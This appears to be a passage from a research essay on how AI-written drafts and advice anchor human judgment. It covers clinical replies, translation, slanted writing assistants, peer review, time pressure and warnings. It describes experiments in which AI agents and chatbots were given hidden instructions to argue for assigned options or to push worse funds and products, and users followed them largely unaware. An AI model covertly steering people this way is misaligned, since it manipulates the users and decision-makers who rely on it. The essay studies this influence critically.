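Length is a crude measure, and patients may prefer longer replies, but the edited replies also resembled GPT-4's drafts in content more than they resembled the doctors' own replies. They gave more general education and self-care advice and less direct instruction about what to do next. The doctors judged that 11 of 156 drafts could have caused severe harm if sent unedited, and one could have led to a death, mostly because the draft understated how urgently the patient needed care. A draft can do this even if every sentence in it is accurate.

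Clinicians seem much less likely to accept AI drafts in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. Many felt that the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Researchers who worry that people underuse advice could cite these pilots, just as others cite the planted errors as evidence of overreliance.

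The pilots don't show how much a draft influences the clinician who uses it. Clinicians choose which drafts to use, and presumably prefer those already close to what they would have written, so a close match between draft and reply may reflect that choice. They may also choose for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In one study described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, 49 health professionals rated replies written by doctors and by GPT-3.5. They scored the model's replies higher for empathy and readability, but scores for accuracy and relevance did not differ significantly.

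### Edited machine translations

*Post-editese* (2019), by the computational linguist Antonio Toral, compared translations that people produced by editing a machine's version with translations that people wrote from scratch. Editing removed the machine's mistakes, but the edited translations still had a simpler, less varied vocabulary and followed the structure of the original language more closely, as machine translations tend to do.

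Staying close to the machine's version doesn't necessarily make a translation worse. *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013) found that professional translators worked faster and produced better translations when they started from a machine's suggestion. The similarity may not be evidence of anchoring either. Guidelines from TAUS, a translation industry organisation, tell editors to keep as much of the machine's output as possible when an adequate result is enough. On such jobs, changing an awkward but correct sentence wastes the client's money, so much of the similarity could be deliberate.

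The loss of variety is easier to see across many translations than in any one of them. Ten translators who would each phrase a difficult sentence differently on their own may all keep the machine's phrasing when they edit the same draft, because none of them has a reason to object to it.

### Writing assistants that take a side

Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether an AI writing assistant could change the opinion people express. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had configured the assistant to favour the view that social media is either good or bad for society.

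Independent judges found that the opinions in the finished posts had moved towards the assistant's side. Participants then answered a survey without suggestions from the assistant, and their answers moved in the same direction, which suggests that they hadn't accepted its suggestions only because that was easier than typing. Some may have wanted to be consistent with what they had just written, and a survey taken minutes later can't show whether the change lasted. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a draft can influence what its editor claims to believe, and researchers have since tested whether warnings prevent this.

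Assistants that nobody has deliberately slanted may also change what people argue. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to a language model. People who relied heavily on the model were nearly 70% more likely to take a neutral position. However, participants with access chose how much to use it. Only about half used it heavily, and 12 refused to let it write any of the essay. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness might be the most willing to hand over the writing, so the model may not have made them neutral.

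Another part of the research avoids this problem because no human editor chose how much to accept. Abdulhai and colleagues asked three language models to revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using feedback from a human expert. The models changed the essays' meaning more than the students had in their own revisions, even when the models were asked to correct only the grammar. One grammar edit nearly reversed a student's claim that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", changing it to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

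The edited sentence reads well, so a reviewer would have to compare it with the original to notice the problem. Writing first doesn't guarantee that the final text expresses the writer's own view, because a writer who then asks a model to tidy the text has to review the model's version as a draft.

### An agent whose side depended on a coin flip

Experts increasingly ask an AI agent to carry out a whole analysis, which involves many choices about method. The usual assumption is that experts "still make the decisions that matter" (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 2026). Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, tested this in a randomised trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published in October 2026. They recruited 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

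The analysts had to estimate whether a farm advisory service had raised productivity at a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, and discontinue it otherwise. But the board hadn't defined productivity, and the analysts had to make four choices about method to produce an estimate. Each choice was between two defensible options and could change the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold.

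A virtual coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option. It could not falsify data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the instructions, and none guessed. The table shows how often they sided with the agent, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

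| Choice | Options | Analysts who took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes before and after joining, or current levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms the estimate covers | Those that joined, or all members | 81% |

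Overall, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The main result was an effect of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). This is the difference between how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative, or roughly 86% minus 14%. As with randomly assigned drafts in a housing office, this means that at least 72% of the choices would have been different if the agent had been assigned to favour the other option.

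KIberblick's German report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that in 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, so the analyst had no stated opinion to defend. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

But analysts often deferred to the agent even after stating their own preference. In the 38 cases where an analyst stated a preference before the agent did, the analyst changed their mind 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different option on two of the choices, and the analyst accepted its recommendation.

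That is a much stronger response than in research on advice, where people who have formed an opinion usually move less than halfway towards someone else's. The comparison is imperfect because an analyst has to pick one method rather than compromise between two. The agent also gave reasons and could answer objections, while participants in most advice experiments see only a number.

### How the agent influenced the recommendation

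Finally, the analysts recommended what the board should do, and another coin flip determined which recommendation the agent favoured. When the agent favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when the agent favoured discontinuing the service. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate this smaller effect at 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With only 50 recommendations, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, so the result doesn't show that analysts resisted the agent at this stage.

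The analysts also had less to decide by then, because the recommendation mostly depended on whether their estimate was above or below the board's threshold, and the agent had already influenced the choices behind that estimate. In an unplanned analysis, the four coin flips about method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

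The analysis was unplanned and covered few recommendations, so it needs repeating, but the explanation is plausible and matters for how organisations check AI-assisted work. The recommendation usually follows from the estimate, so a manager who checks only whether it does would find nothing wrong.

### What the analysts said about their choices

After finishing, the analysts explained why they had chosen each option over the other, without access to their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions correctly. But 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had sided with the agent on all four choices were about as confident (71 out of 100 on average) as the rest (73).

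It would be unfair to call the analysts dishonest for not mentioning the AI's suggestion. When asked why they had compared farms before and after joining, they would naturally give the statistical reason, just as they might if a colleague had suggested the method. They may also have found the argument convincing and adopted it. But readers of their answers could not know that a coin flip had settled most of these choices. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

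### Anchoring, persuasion or indifference

The trial provides strong evidence that the agent caused most of the choices, but much weaker evidence that it did so through anchoring. Some analysts might have stayed close to the agent's option because it came first, which would be anchoring. Others might have been persuaded by a good argument, or thought both methods were fine and seen no point in arguing. The agent presented an option, argued for it and offered to write the code, so all three explanations predict the same result.

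We can't tell from the repeated arguments whether the analysts were persuaded, because indifferent analysts who needed something to write in the questionnaire would also repeat what the agent had told them.

A further trial could separate the explanations by having the agent name an option without giving reasons. If analysts still followed it, persuasion could not be the cause. Another group could see the best argument for each option in random order, so that any remaining difference would be due to order. To test for indifference, researchers could ask analysts beforehand how much they would mind using each method.

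Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial has other limits. It used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Someone who had worked with the cooperative for years might have had firmer views on what productivity means. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, which is weaker than registering it beforehand. The 72-point effect is too large for the late registration to explain, but the timing matters more for the borderline result on recommendations.

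IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence on the analysts. However, a sample of 50 could only have revealed large differences, and almost a third of the analysts had worked in analysis for two years or less, according to KIberblick.

Agents also aren't usually instructed to argue for one side. In everyday use, an agent might describe both options, and analysts might then follow it less often. Or the instructions might matter little, because agents favor some options even without them. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

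An experiment with worse advice found a smaller shift. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers raised the share of people who preferred a worse option by up to 38 percentage points, and that most participants still called them helpful. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but people may find it easier to resist an adviser when something is wrong with the advice, which was not the case for Anthropic's analysts.

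### What is lost when neither option is wrong

An analyst who followed the agent on all four choices made no error, since competent statisticians could defend each one. The usual measures of appropriate reliance don't apply because they require a right answer. Someone who thinks following a first answer is mostly reasonable could add that the agent's suggestions were informed by the data, came with honest reasons and saved time. If two methods are equally good, it makes sense to use the one someone has offered to carry out.

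The agent also seems to have reduced serious mistakes and saved time. Of another 11 analysts who worked without AI, six made serious mistakes in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with the agent. According to 新智元, these 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others, and the group is very small. But an organisation that banned agents to protect its analysts' independence could end up with more invalid results.

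Even so, some of the choices were about priorities as well as statistics. Weighting every farm equally gives the cooperative's small farmers the same importance as its large ones, while weighting by production favours the large ones. The board might have had a view on this if an analyst had raised it. When the analyst accepts whichever option the agent favours, nobody has decided whose farms matter more, although the report will read as if someone had. Turner has a similar concern that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices its author barely considered.

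A signature also becomes weaker evidence. Readers of a recommendation signed by an expert usually assume that the expert judged independently, and they may give the recommendation extra weight for that reason. If the judgment was mostly the agent's, the signature shows only that the expert found it acceptable.

The harm could be greater when many teams work on the same question. Suppose ten teams would split evenly between two methods if they worked alone. If they all use an agent that favours one method, and follow it as often as these analysts did, eight or nine will choose that method. Anyone comparing their reports would see broad agreement and might conclude that the method was clearly better. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned about this kind of false consensus, including in AI safety research.

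However, differences between human teams are not always valuable. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) discusses a project in which many teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. A reanalysis found that researchers' prior beliefs about the answer were a major reason their results differed. When the instructions for two AI agents included an anti-immigration belief, the agents' average estimates hardly changed. Using an agent might therefore remove some ideological bias from research, but it would also hide how much the answer depends on the method, which readers can learn from teams that disagree.

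### A conference that allowed limited AI help

The largest randomised trial of AI help in real reviewing, held at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), found almost no effect on decisions (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The conference received more than 24,000 papers. Its organisers used a conservative policy, which banned language models at every stage of reviewing, and a permissive one, which let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own writing. Authors and reviewers could state a preference, and the organisers randomly assigned a subset of the papers and reviewers to one policy or the other.

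Acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, and reviewers' confidence was nearly the same. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 5.5–7% longer, and the area chairs who supervised the reviewers rated those reviews 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Part of that small difference was due to length.

This is reassuring about the kind of help the organisers allowed, but it isn't a test of AI drafts. The permissive policy banned reviewers from asking a model to write a review, outline one, or suggest a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers who followed the rules judged the paper themselves and wrote down their judgment before using a model on the text, so they had no draft verdict to anchor on.

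Many reviewers didn't follow the rules. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one banned use. Some reviewers in both groups therefore probably worked from AI drafts, which makes the groups more alike and any effect of drafts harder to detect.

A rough calculation shows how little the policy might have changed the average score. Kim and colleagues used the AI-text detector Pangram, which classified 52.2% of reviews as human-written under the conservative policy and 37.0% under the permissive one, so the policy changed the classification of about 15% of reviews. If all of those had been AI drafts, and a draft raised the score by half a point, the average would have risen by less than 0.08. The true effect would be even smaller, because detectors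 often mistake human reviews polished by a model for reviews written by one.

Averages could also miss a strong influence that works in both directions. If drafts raised the scores of some papers and lowered those of others, the mean might stay the same while individual authors gained or lost a place at the conference. In the Anthropic trial, the agent favoured each option about half of the time, so without a record of the coin flips its influence would have largely cancelled out in the totals.

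There is some evidence that AI-written reviews are more generous. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews from another machine learning conference, the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, where an earlier analysis had classified 21% of reviews as AI-generated or heavily AI-edited. The AI-generated reviews gave scores a point higher on average and paid less attention to a paper's clarity and significance. But reviewers weren't assigned to use AI, and those who have it write the whole review may be less critical anyway, or may do so more often for papers they know little about. Organisers could measure the effect of the drafts themselves by taking papers they have already decided on and randomly giving new reviewers either a favourable or an unfavourable draft.

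## Time pressure and mental load

Most of the reviewers described so far had no other cases waiting. Hospital and office staff usually have a queue, and their managers may have introduced drafts to help them get through it faster. If hurried or distracted people rely more on drafts, experiments with unhurried participants will understate how much drafts influence decisions at work.

Step-by-step adjustment takes effort, so people with less time or attention should stop closer to the anchor. Selective accessibility gives less reason to expect a difference because, as *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* points out, it relies on a fairly automatic process. Automation bias should increase under time pressure or mental load because busy reviewers can easily skip checking.

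A rational reviewer should also rely more on a good draft when time is short, because extra time on one case delays the others and the reviewer's own hurried opinion is probably less accurate. Greater reliance under time pressure therefore isn't enough to show bias. It would be better evidence of bias if time pressure also moved reviewers further towards drafts that were worse than their own hurried judgment.

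### Mental load and alcohol

Epley and Gilovich tested whether people adjust less when they are less able to think hard. According to Lieder, they found that alcohol, time pressure and mental load (having to keep something else in mind while answering) all reduced how far people moved from their starting point, or anchor. People generated the anchors themselves in these experiments. Earlier experiments in which researchers provided the anchors found no effect of time pressure.

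A draft is a provided anchor, so these results suggest that mental load shouldn't much change how strongly a draft anchors reviewers. But Simmons and colleagues argue that people do adjust from provided anchors, though they don't always know whether to adjust up or down. If people under load make smaller adjustments in both directions, their average answer might stay the same while their individual answers cluster more closely around the anchor.

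The effect of load may not be reliable even for self-generated anchors. *Replicating Epley and Gilovich* by Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2022), the replication mentioned earlier, tested both kinds of anchor with 653 participants and found no effect of load, though it didn't retest alcohol. The four time-limit studies above also found that less time made almost no difference, so there is little evidence that busy people anchor more on numbers in simple estimation tasks. Reviewers might still behave differently, because accepting a draft saves them work.

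### Pathologists working against a countdown

The best evidence from professionals comes from Rosbach and colleagues, who studied how pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. A genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few of them. Counting every cell takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

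The 28 experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, each estimated the percentage for 20 images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
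|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Right answers that became wrong after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases (percentage points) | 19.42 | 27.79 |
| Weight on the expert's own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
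| Average reliance score | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as right if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because one common DNA sequencing method needs at least that share. Experts changed a right answer to a wrong one after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%, and a wrong answer to a right one after correct advice in 29. The AI reduced the average error, but it seems to have moved slightly more estimates to the wrong side of the threshold than to the right side. That difference could easily be due to chance.

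The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent. There were only 19 in each half of the data, however, so the true rate could have risen or fallen by about four percentage points. The errors in these cases were larger under the time limit, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe automation bias, but they reported the averages without a statistical test. A rough calculation from their figures gives a 95% confidence interval of −4 to 21 points for the difference, so this evidence is weak.

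The weights come from a statistical model that predicts the expert's final estimate:

final estimate = constant + (weight on own estimate × own earlier estimate) + (weight on AI × AI's estimate)

Suppose two experts give the same first-round estimate, but one then sees an AI estimate 10 points higher than the one the other sees. The model predicts that this expert's final estimate will be 4.1 points higher without a time limit and 4.8 points higher with one. Experts with a time limit therefore gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own, but the limit made only a small difference.

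The reliance score is the distance the expert moved from the first estimate, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance that remained to the AI's estimate. It rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the time limit (p = 0.017). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), another paper on the experiment, reports that the experts were about as confident in their hurried answers, averaging 3.63 on a five-point scale with the limit and 3.65 without it.

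A change of this size could be entirely rational. If the AI's typical error was the same as an unhurried expert's, the earlier formula for combining two estimates puts the best weight on the AI's estimate at 0.50 without the time limit and 0.56 with it. Rosbach and colleagues found a similar increase, although the AI's true error may have been different.

Some of the change may not involve the AI. Suppose an expert estimates 40% in the first round. Two weeks later, the expert ignores the AI's 60% and says 46%, only because estimates by eye vary. The reliance score would still be 6 / (6 + 14), or 0.30. Hurried estimates probably vary more, which would raise the score even if nobody relied more on the AI. The same problem affects the weights.

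Experience seems to have mattered more than the time limit. Rosbach and colleagues divided the experts into four groups by experience, from under 5 years to over 15, and reliance fell by about 0.06 from each group to the next. The predicted gap between the least and most experienced groups is therefore about 0.18, three times the effect of the time limit, though only two experts had less than 5 years' experience.

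The experts also gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that they could partly tell good advice from bad. But an expert whose first estimate was badly wrong would probably come closer to the truth on a second attempt even without the AI's advice, and so would also move closer to the AI's estimate when it was accurate.

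### Why other experiments disagree

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) report that people searching for targets in a simulated drone task relied more on an automated aid when they had less time. Relying on it more improved performance when the aid was highly reliable, but hurried people with an unreliable aid did worse. They suggest that time pressure could stop people from underusing reliable automation. But a manager would first have to know that the automation was reliable, and could then tell the staff that instead of rushing them.

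Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found no sign that people depended more on an aid under time pressure. They asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with either five or ten seconds per image. For half of the images, participants had an aid that was right 85% of the time. Accuracy was 90.4% for people with ten seconds and 83.7% for those with five, and the aid did not significantly change this gap.

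Rieger and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiments may have used much tighter time limits, which forced people to depend on the aid. Their own participants also had little reason to depend on it, since they were right 88.3% of the time without the aid and 86.3% with it. A better aid seems to help more. Rieger and Manzey's later study of simulated medical images, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, found that time pressure harmed unaided performance but not performance with a highly reliable aid.

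How people receive advice also matters. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked 316 online participants to use a list of rules about symptoms to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of the participants saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien.

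| | Score without timer | Score with timer | Followed wrong or inferior advice without timer | Followed wrong or inferior advice with timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | | |
| AI's advice shown with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| AI's advice shown after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

An inferior medicine earned half a point, so the AI alone would have scored 70%. Without the AI, people scored nearly as well when untimed but far worse when timed, so hurried participants had a good reason to rely on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues count following wrong or inferior advice as overreliance, but hurried people might have chosen some of the same inferior medicines without any advice.

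Participants who followed a lot of wrong or inferior advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. Under the timer, the half of participants who relied less on the AI did better than both the AI alone and people without AI, while the other half did not significantly outperform the AI. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles, the more reliant half scored 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when it came after their own answer. The less reliant half did about equally well either way, so making everyone answer first might only slow that half down.

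The results may also conflict because people who run out of time keep whatever answer is already in place. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before seeing an AI's recommendation. Shortening the time for the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but shortening the time to reconsider it usually made people rely on the AI less, because they already had an answer and changing it took time. When a reviewer opens a file that contains a draft, the draft is the answer already in place, so the same pressure should increase reliance on it.

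The luggage experiment fits this idea. If participants didn't respond in time, the researchers counted the bag as safe. Halving the time reduced accuracy by 9.4 percentage points for bags that contained a weapon but only 4.0 points for bags that didn't. Time pressure could have a similar effect in an office that sends drafts automatically unless someone objects by a deadline.

### Checking compared with starting again

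Reviewers save time with a draft only if checking it is quicker than doing the work themselves, or if they don't check it properly. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that the difficulty of checking automated output may contribute to automation bias.

The tasks in these experiments differ in how much easier it is to check a suggestion than to do the task unaided. In the alien puzzles, participants could check a recommended medicine by following one or two rules, but finding the best medicine meant comparing several. In the luggage task, the aid didn't show where a weapon might be, so checking a "no threat" message meant searching the whole bag, just as without the aid. Checking a tumour percentage mostly means making another estimate, although the pathologists could also look at the cells the AI had marked.

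Reliance rose most clearly in the puzzles, where checking was easiest. But it also rose in the drone task, where people presumably had to search for the target themselves to check the aid. The effort of checking therefore doesn't explain the results on its own, and none of these experiments varied it separately. Researchers could vary it by giving everyone the same advice and time limit, but telling only some of them where to find the evidence.

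Easy checks can also miss the most important problem. Participants in the alien experiment could quickly confirm that a medicine was acceptable without learning that a better one existed. Likewise, a housing officer can check the dates in a draft letter much faster than they can decide whether £100 is fair compensation for a winter without heating, so under pressure they may correct only the dates.

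### From countdowns to caseloads

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure at work usually comes from the number of cases rather than a timer on each one. A busy reviewer can therefore spend longer on some cases than on others. Suppose the officer has two hours and needs ten minutes to check a draft against the file, or two minutes to read and sign it. With 12 letters, there is time to check them all. With 24, the officer can check nine and sign the other 15 after a quick read. If references to the relevant pages of the file cut checking to five minutes, the officer could check all 24.

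A countdown puts the same time pressure on every decision, but an officer with a large caseload can choose which letters to check. The result depends on whether the officer checks the drafts most likely to be wrong, those involving the tenants most likely to complain, or just the first nine in the pile. Average reliance on the drafts could look moderate even if most letters got almost no scrutiny.

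The experiments were also short. Each of Rosbach and colleagues' experts judged only ten images with both the AI and the countdown, less than two minutes of work at ten seconds per image. Swaroop and colleagues' main experiment lasted 20 minutes, and the luggage experiment lasted about an hour. None of them tested weeks of routine review, when people might learn which drafts tend to be wrong, or stop checking after hundreds of correct drafts in a row. Errors were common in these experiments, and people may watch less carefully for errors they rarely see.

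Habits formed under time pressure might last after the pressure ends. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. After a block with the timer, they kept working quickly without it. They may have become better at the puzzles, but if the timer changed how they worked, a busy month could affect how reviewers treat drafts in a quieter month afterward.

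Fatigue is a separate problem from time pressure, because a tired reviewer may have plenty of time. Reichenbach (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, noted that researchers had paid surprisingly little attention to how the user's state affects performance with automation. Tired reviewers might skip checks, or they might realise they are tired and check more carefully. We can't learn which they do by giving reviewers a ten-second countdown.

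An office could test whether caseload changes a draft's influence by withholding the draft in a small random share of cases during both busy and quiet weeks. If showing the draft raised agreement with it from 70% to 76% in quiet weeks and from 62% to 80% in busy ones, its influence would be three times as large in busy weeks, at 18 percentage points instead of 6. To find out whether the added influence was harmful, the office would also need to grade decisions from both kinds of week.

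## Warnings, incentives and deciding before seeing the draft

An office worried about anchoring will probably warn its reviewers first, because that is the easiest remedy. Warned people still end up closer to the first answer than people who never saw it. Warnings may reduce anchoring, but psychologists have had trouble showing even that. Making reviewers answer before they see the draft seems to help more, though it can also lead them to reject good drafts.

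### Warnings and prizes

Timothy Wilson and colleagues ran the classic tests in 1996 with students at the University of Virginia. Each student copied an identification number between 1928 and 1935, said how it compared with the number of doctors in the local phone book, and then estimated the number of doctors. The researchers excluded the few students who said they knew a lot about the subject.

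In one experiment with 58 students, the most accurate answer won a dinner for two. For half, the prize depended on the question about doctors, and for the rest, on a later question about varieties of rice. The number influenced answers to the question about doctors about equally in both groups, but those competing on that question thought it had influenced them less than it influenced other people.

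The warning experiment had 408 students. Some read that a number in their heads could raise their later answers, and that they should try not to let this happen. Others read a false statement that a large number would lower their answers.

| What the students saw | Average estimate of the number of doctors |
|---|---|
| No number | 219 |
| The number, before any warning | 745 |
| The number, with a correct warning (three versions) | 487, 501 and 539 |
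| The number, with a warning about the wrong direction | 641 |

The single-anchor version of the anchoring index, calculated from these averages, is about 0.31 without a warning and between 0.16 and 0.19 with a correct one. Correct warnings may therefore have removed almost half of the effect, but the differences between warned and unwarned groups were not statistically significant, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they did. Every group that saw the number still gave significantly higher estimates than the group that didn't, so Wilson and colleagues concluded that the warnings had failed.

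The students who received the wrong warning gave higher estimates than those who received a correct one. They apparently couldn't sense how the number had changed their answers, so they corrected in the direction the researchers suggested. Wilson and colleagues argue that warnings work poorly because people need to know both the size and the direction of an influence to undo it, and they can't observe either. Even the students who said the number had no effect on them gave an average estimate of 365.

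Epley and Gilovich expected warnings and rewards to work only on anchors that people generate themselves, because only those involve deliberate adjustment, and they reported this pattern in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005). But their warning experiment had only 48 participants, and Smith and Norris did not replicate its result with 599 people in three samples in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors* (2019). For self-generated anchors, the warning slightly increased adjustment in one sample, made no difference in another and reduced it in the third. For provided anchors, which are more like drafts, the warning accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in how far people adjusted.

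The replication by Röseler, Bögler and colleagues mentioned earlier also found no effect of a warning. The failed replication in FORRT's record for *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* found evidence that a warning does not change how much people adjust from anchors they generate themselves.

### Knowing which way the draft is wrong

Simmons and colleagues attribute the weak effect of rewards to people's uncertainty about which way to adjust. Someone who considers whether a buffalo has 500,000 hairs and then guesses 520,000 may, when offered money for accuracy, move back towards 500,000.

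In one experiment, 249 students answered ten questions with either a high or a low anchor. All the students read an instruction meant to stop them from treating the anchors as informative. The researchers told some students whether the right answer was above or below the anchor, and offered some a chance to win $100 for the most accurate answers.

The average anchoring index was 0.51 for students who didn't know the direction and 0.32 for those who did. Some of this difference is expected, because people who know the direction can't move the wrong way. The prize reduced anchoring on all ten questions when students knew the direction, but made no overall difference when they didn't.

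In another experiment, 127 students answered eight questions and could then revise their answers for a prize. On average, they moved 0.26 standard deviations further from implausible anchors but 0.07 back towards plausible ones. Most drafts are plausible, so rewarding reviewers for accuracy may not move them further from a draft.

These results suggest that telling reviewers how drafts tend to be wrong is more useful than telling them to be careful. For example, a housing officer who is told that most drafts about broken heating in the last audit offered too little compensation knows to consider offering more. This only works if the drafts tend to be wrong in the same way, and an office that knows the usual size of the error could correct the drafts before anyone reads them.

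### Warnings about AI

Jakesch and colleagues had found that a slanted writing assistant changed the opinions people expressed. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested whether warnings prevent this. In two preregistered experiments, 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their answers to a survey afterwards moved towards the assistant's position. Neither warning some participants about the bias before they started nor telling others about it after they had finished writing reduced the shift.

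Most participants hadn't noticed that the suggestions were slanted, which may help explain the result. Someone who reads a warning about bias but finds each suggestion fair has nothing obvious to correct. The arguments may also have persuaded people, and an argument isn't bad just because its source is biased. However, similar suggestions had less influence when people read them as ordinary text, so the content of the arguments can't be the whole explanation.

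This defence is harder to make when one option is plainly worse. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When the researchers told a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%. Telling participants that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

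If people follow advice because they assume the adviser is trying to help, this disclosure should have made them more cautious. Perhaps it did, but they still couldn't tell which fund was better, since a customer can distrust the bank without knowing how to compare fees.

Paying people for accuracy has worked somewhat better than warning them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* describes five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could decline to answer any of the difficult questions. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that access to the AI reduced "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and correct answers from 27% to 9%.

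When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people asked for the AI's advice less, followed it less and got more answers right. They also said "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people without AI. But because the advice was wrong by design, anything that made people ignore it was likely to improve their accuracy. The experiments can't show whether the same people would have ignored good advice.

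### Looking for reasons against the draft

An office could ask reviewers to argue against a draft instead of telling them to resist it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested this in 2000 by asking German car experts to value an old car after hearing someone else's suggested price. The suggested price had less influence on the experts who first had to give reasons against it.

This has an advantage over a warning because the experts only had to think about the car and didn't have to guess how much the price had influenced them. In the complaint about a winter without heating, an officer who has to list reasons against the draft's decision might notice the three appointments the engineer cancelled.

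Mussweiler and his colleagues based the technique on selective accessibility, but the direct evidence for that mechanism has since failed to replicate. The technique could instead work because asking people what is wrong with a price suggests to them that something is. If so, reviewers may also move away from correct drafts, because most files contain something that counts against a correct decision. An office should therefore test the technique on good drafts as well as bad ones.

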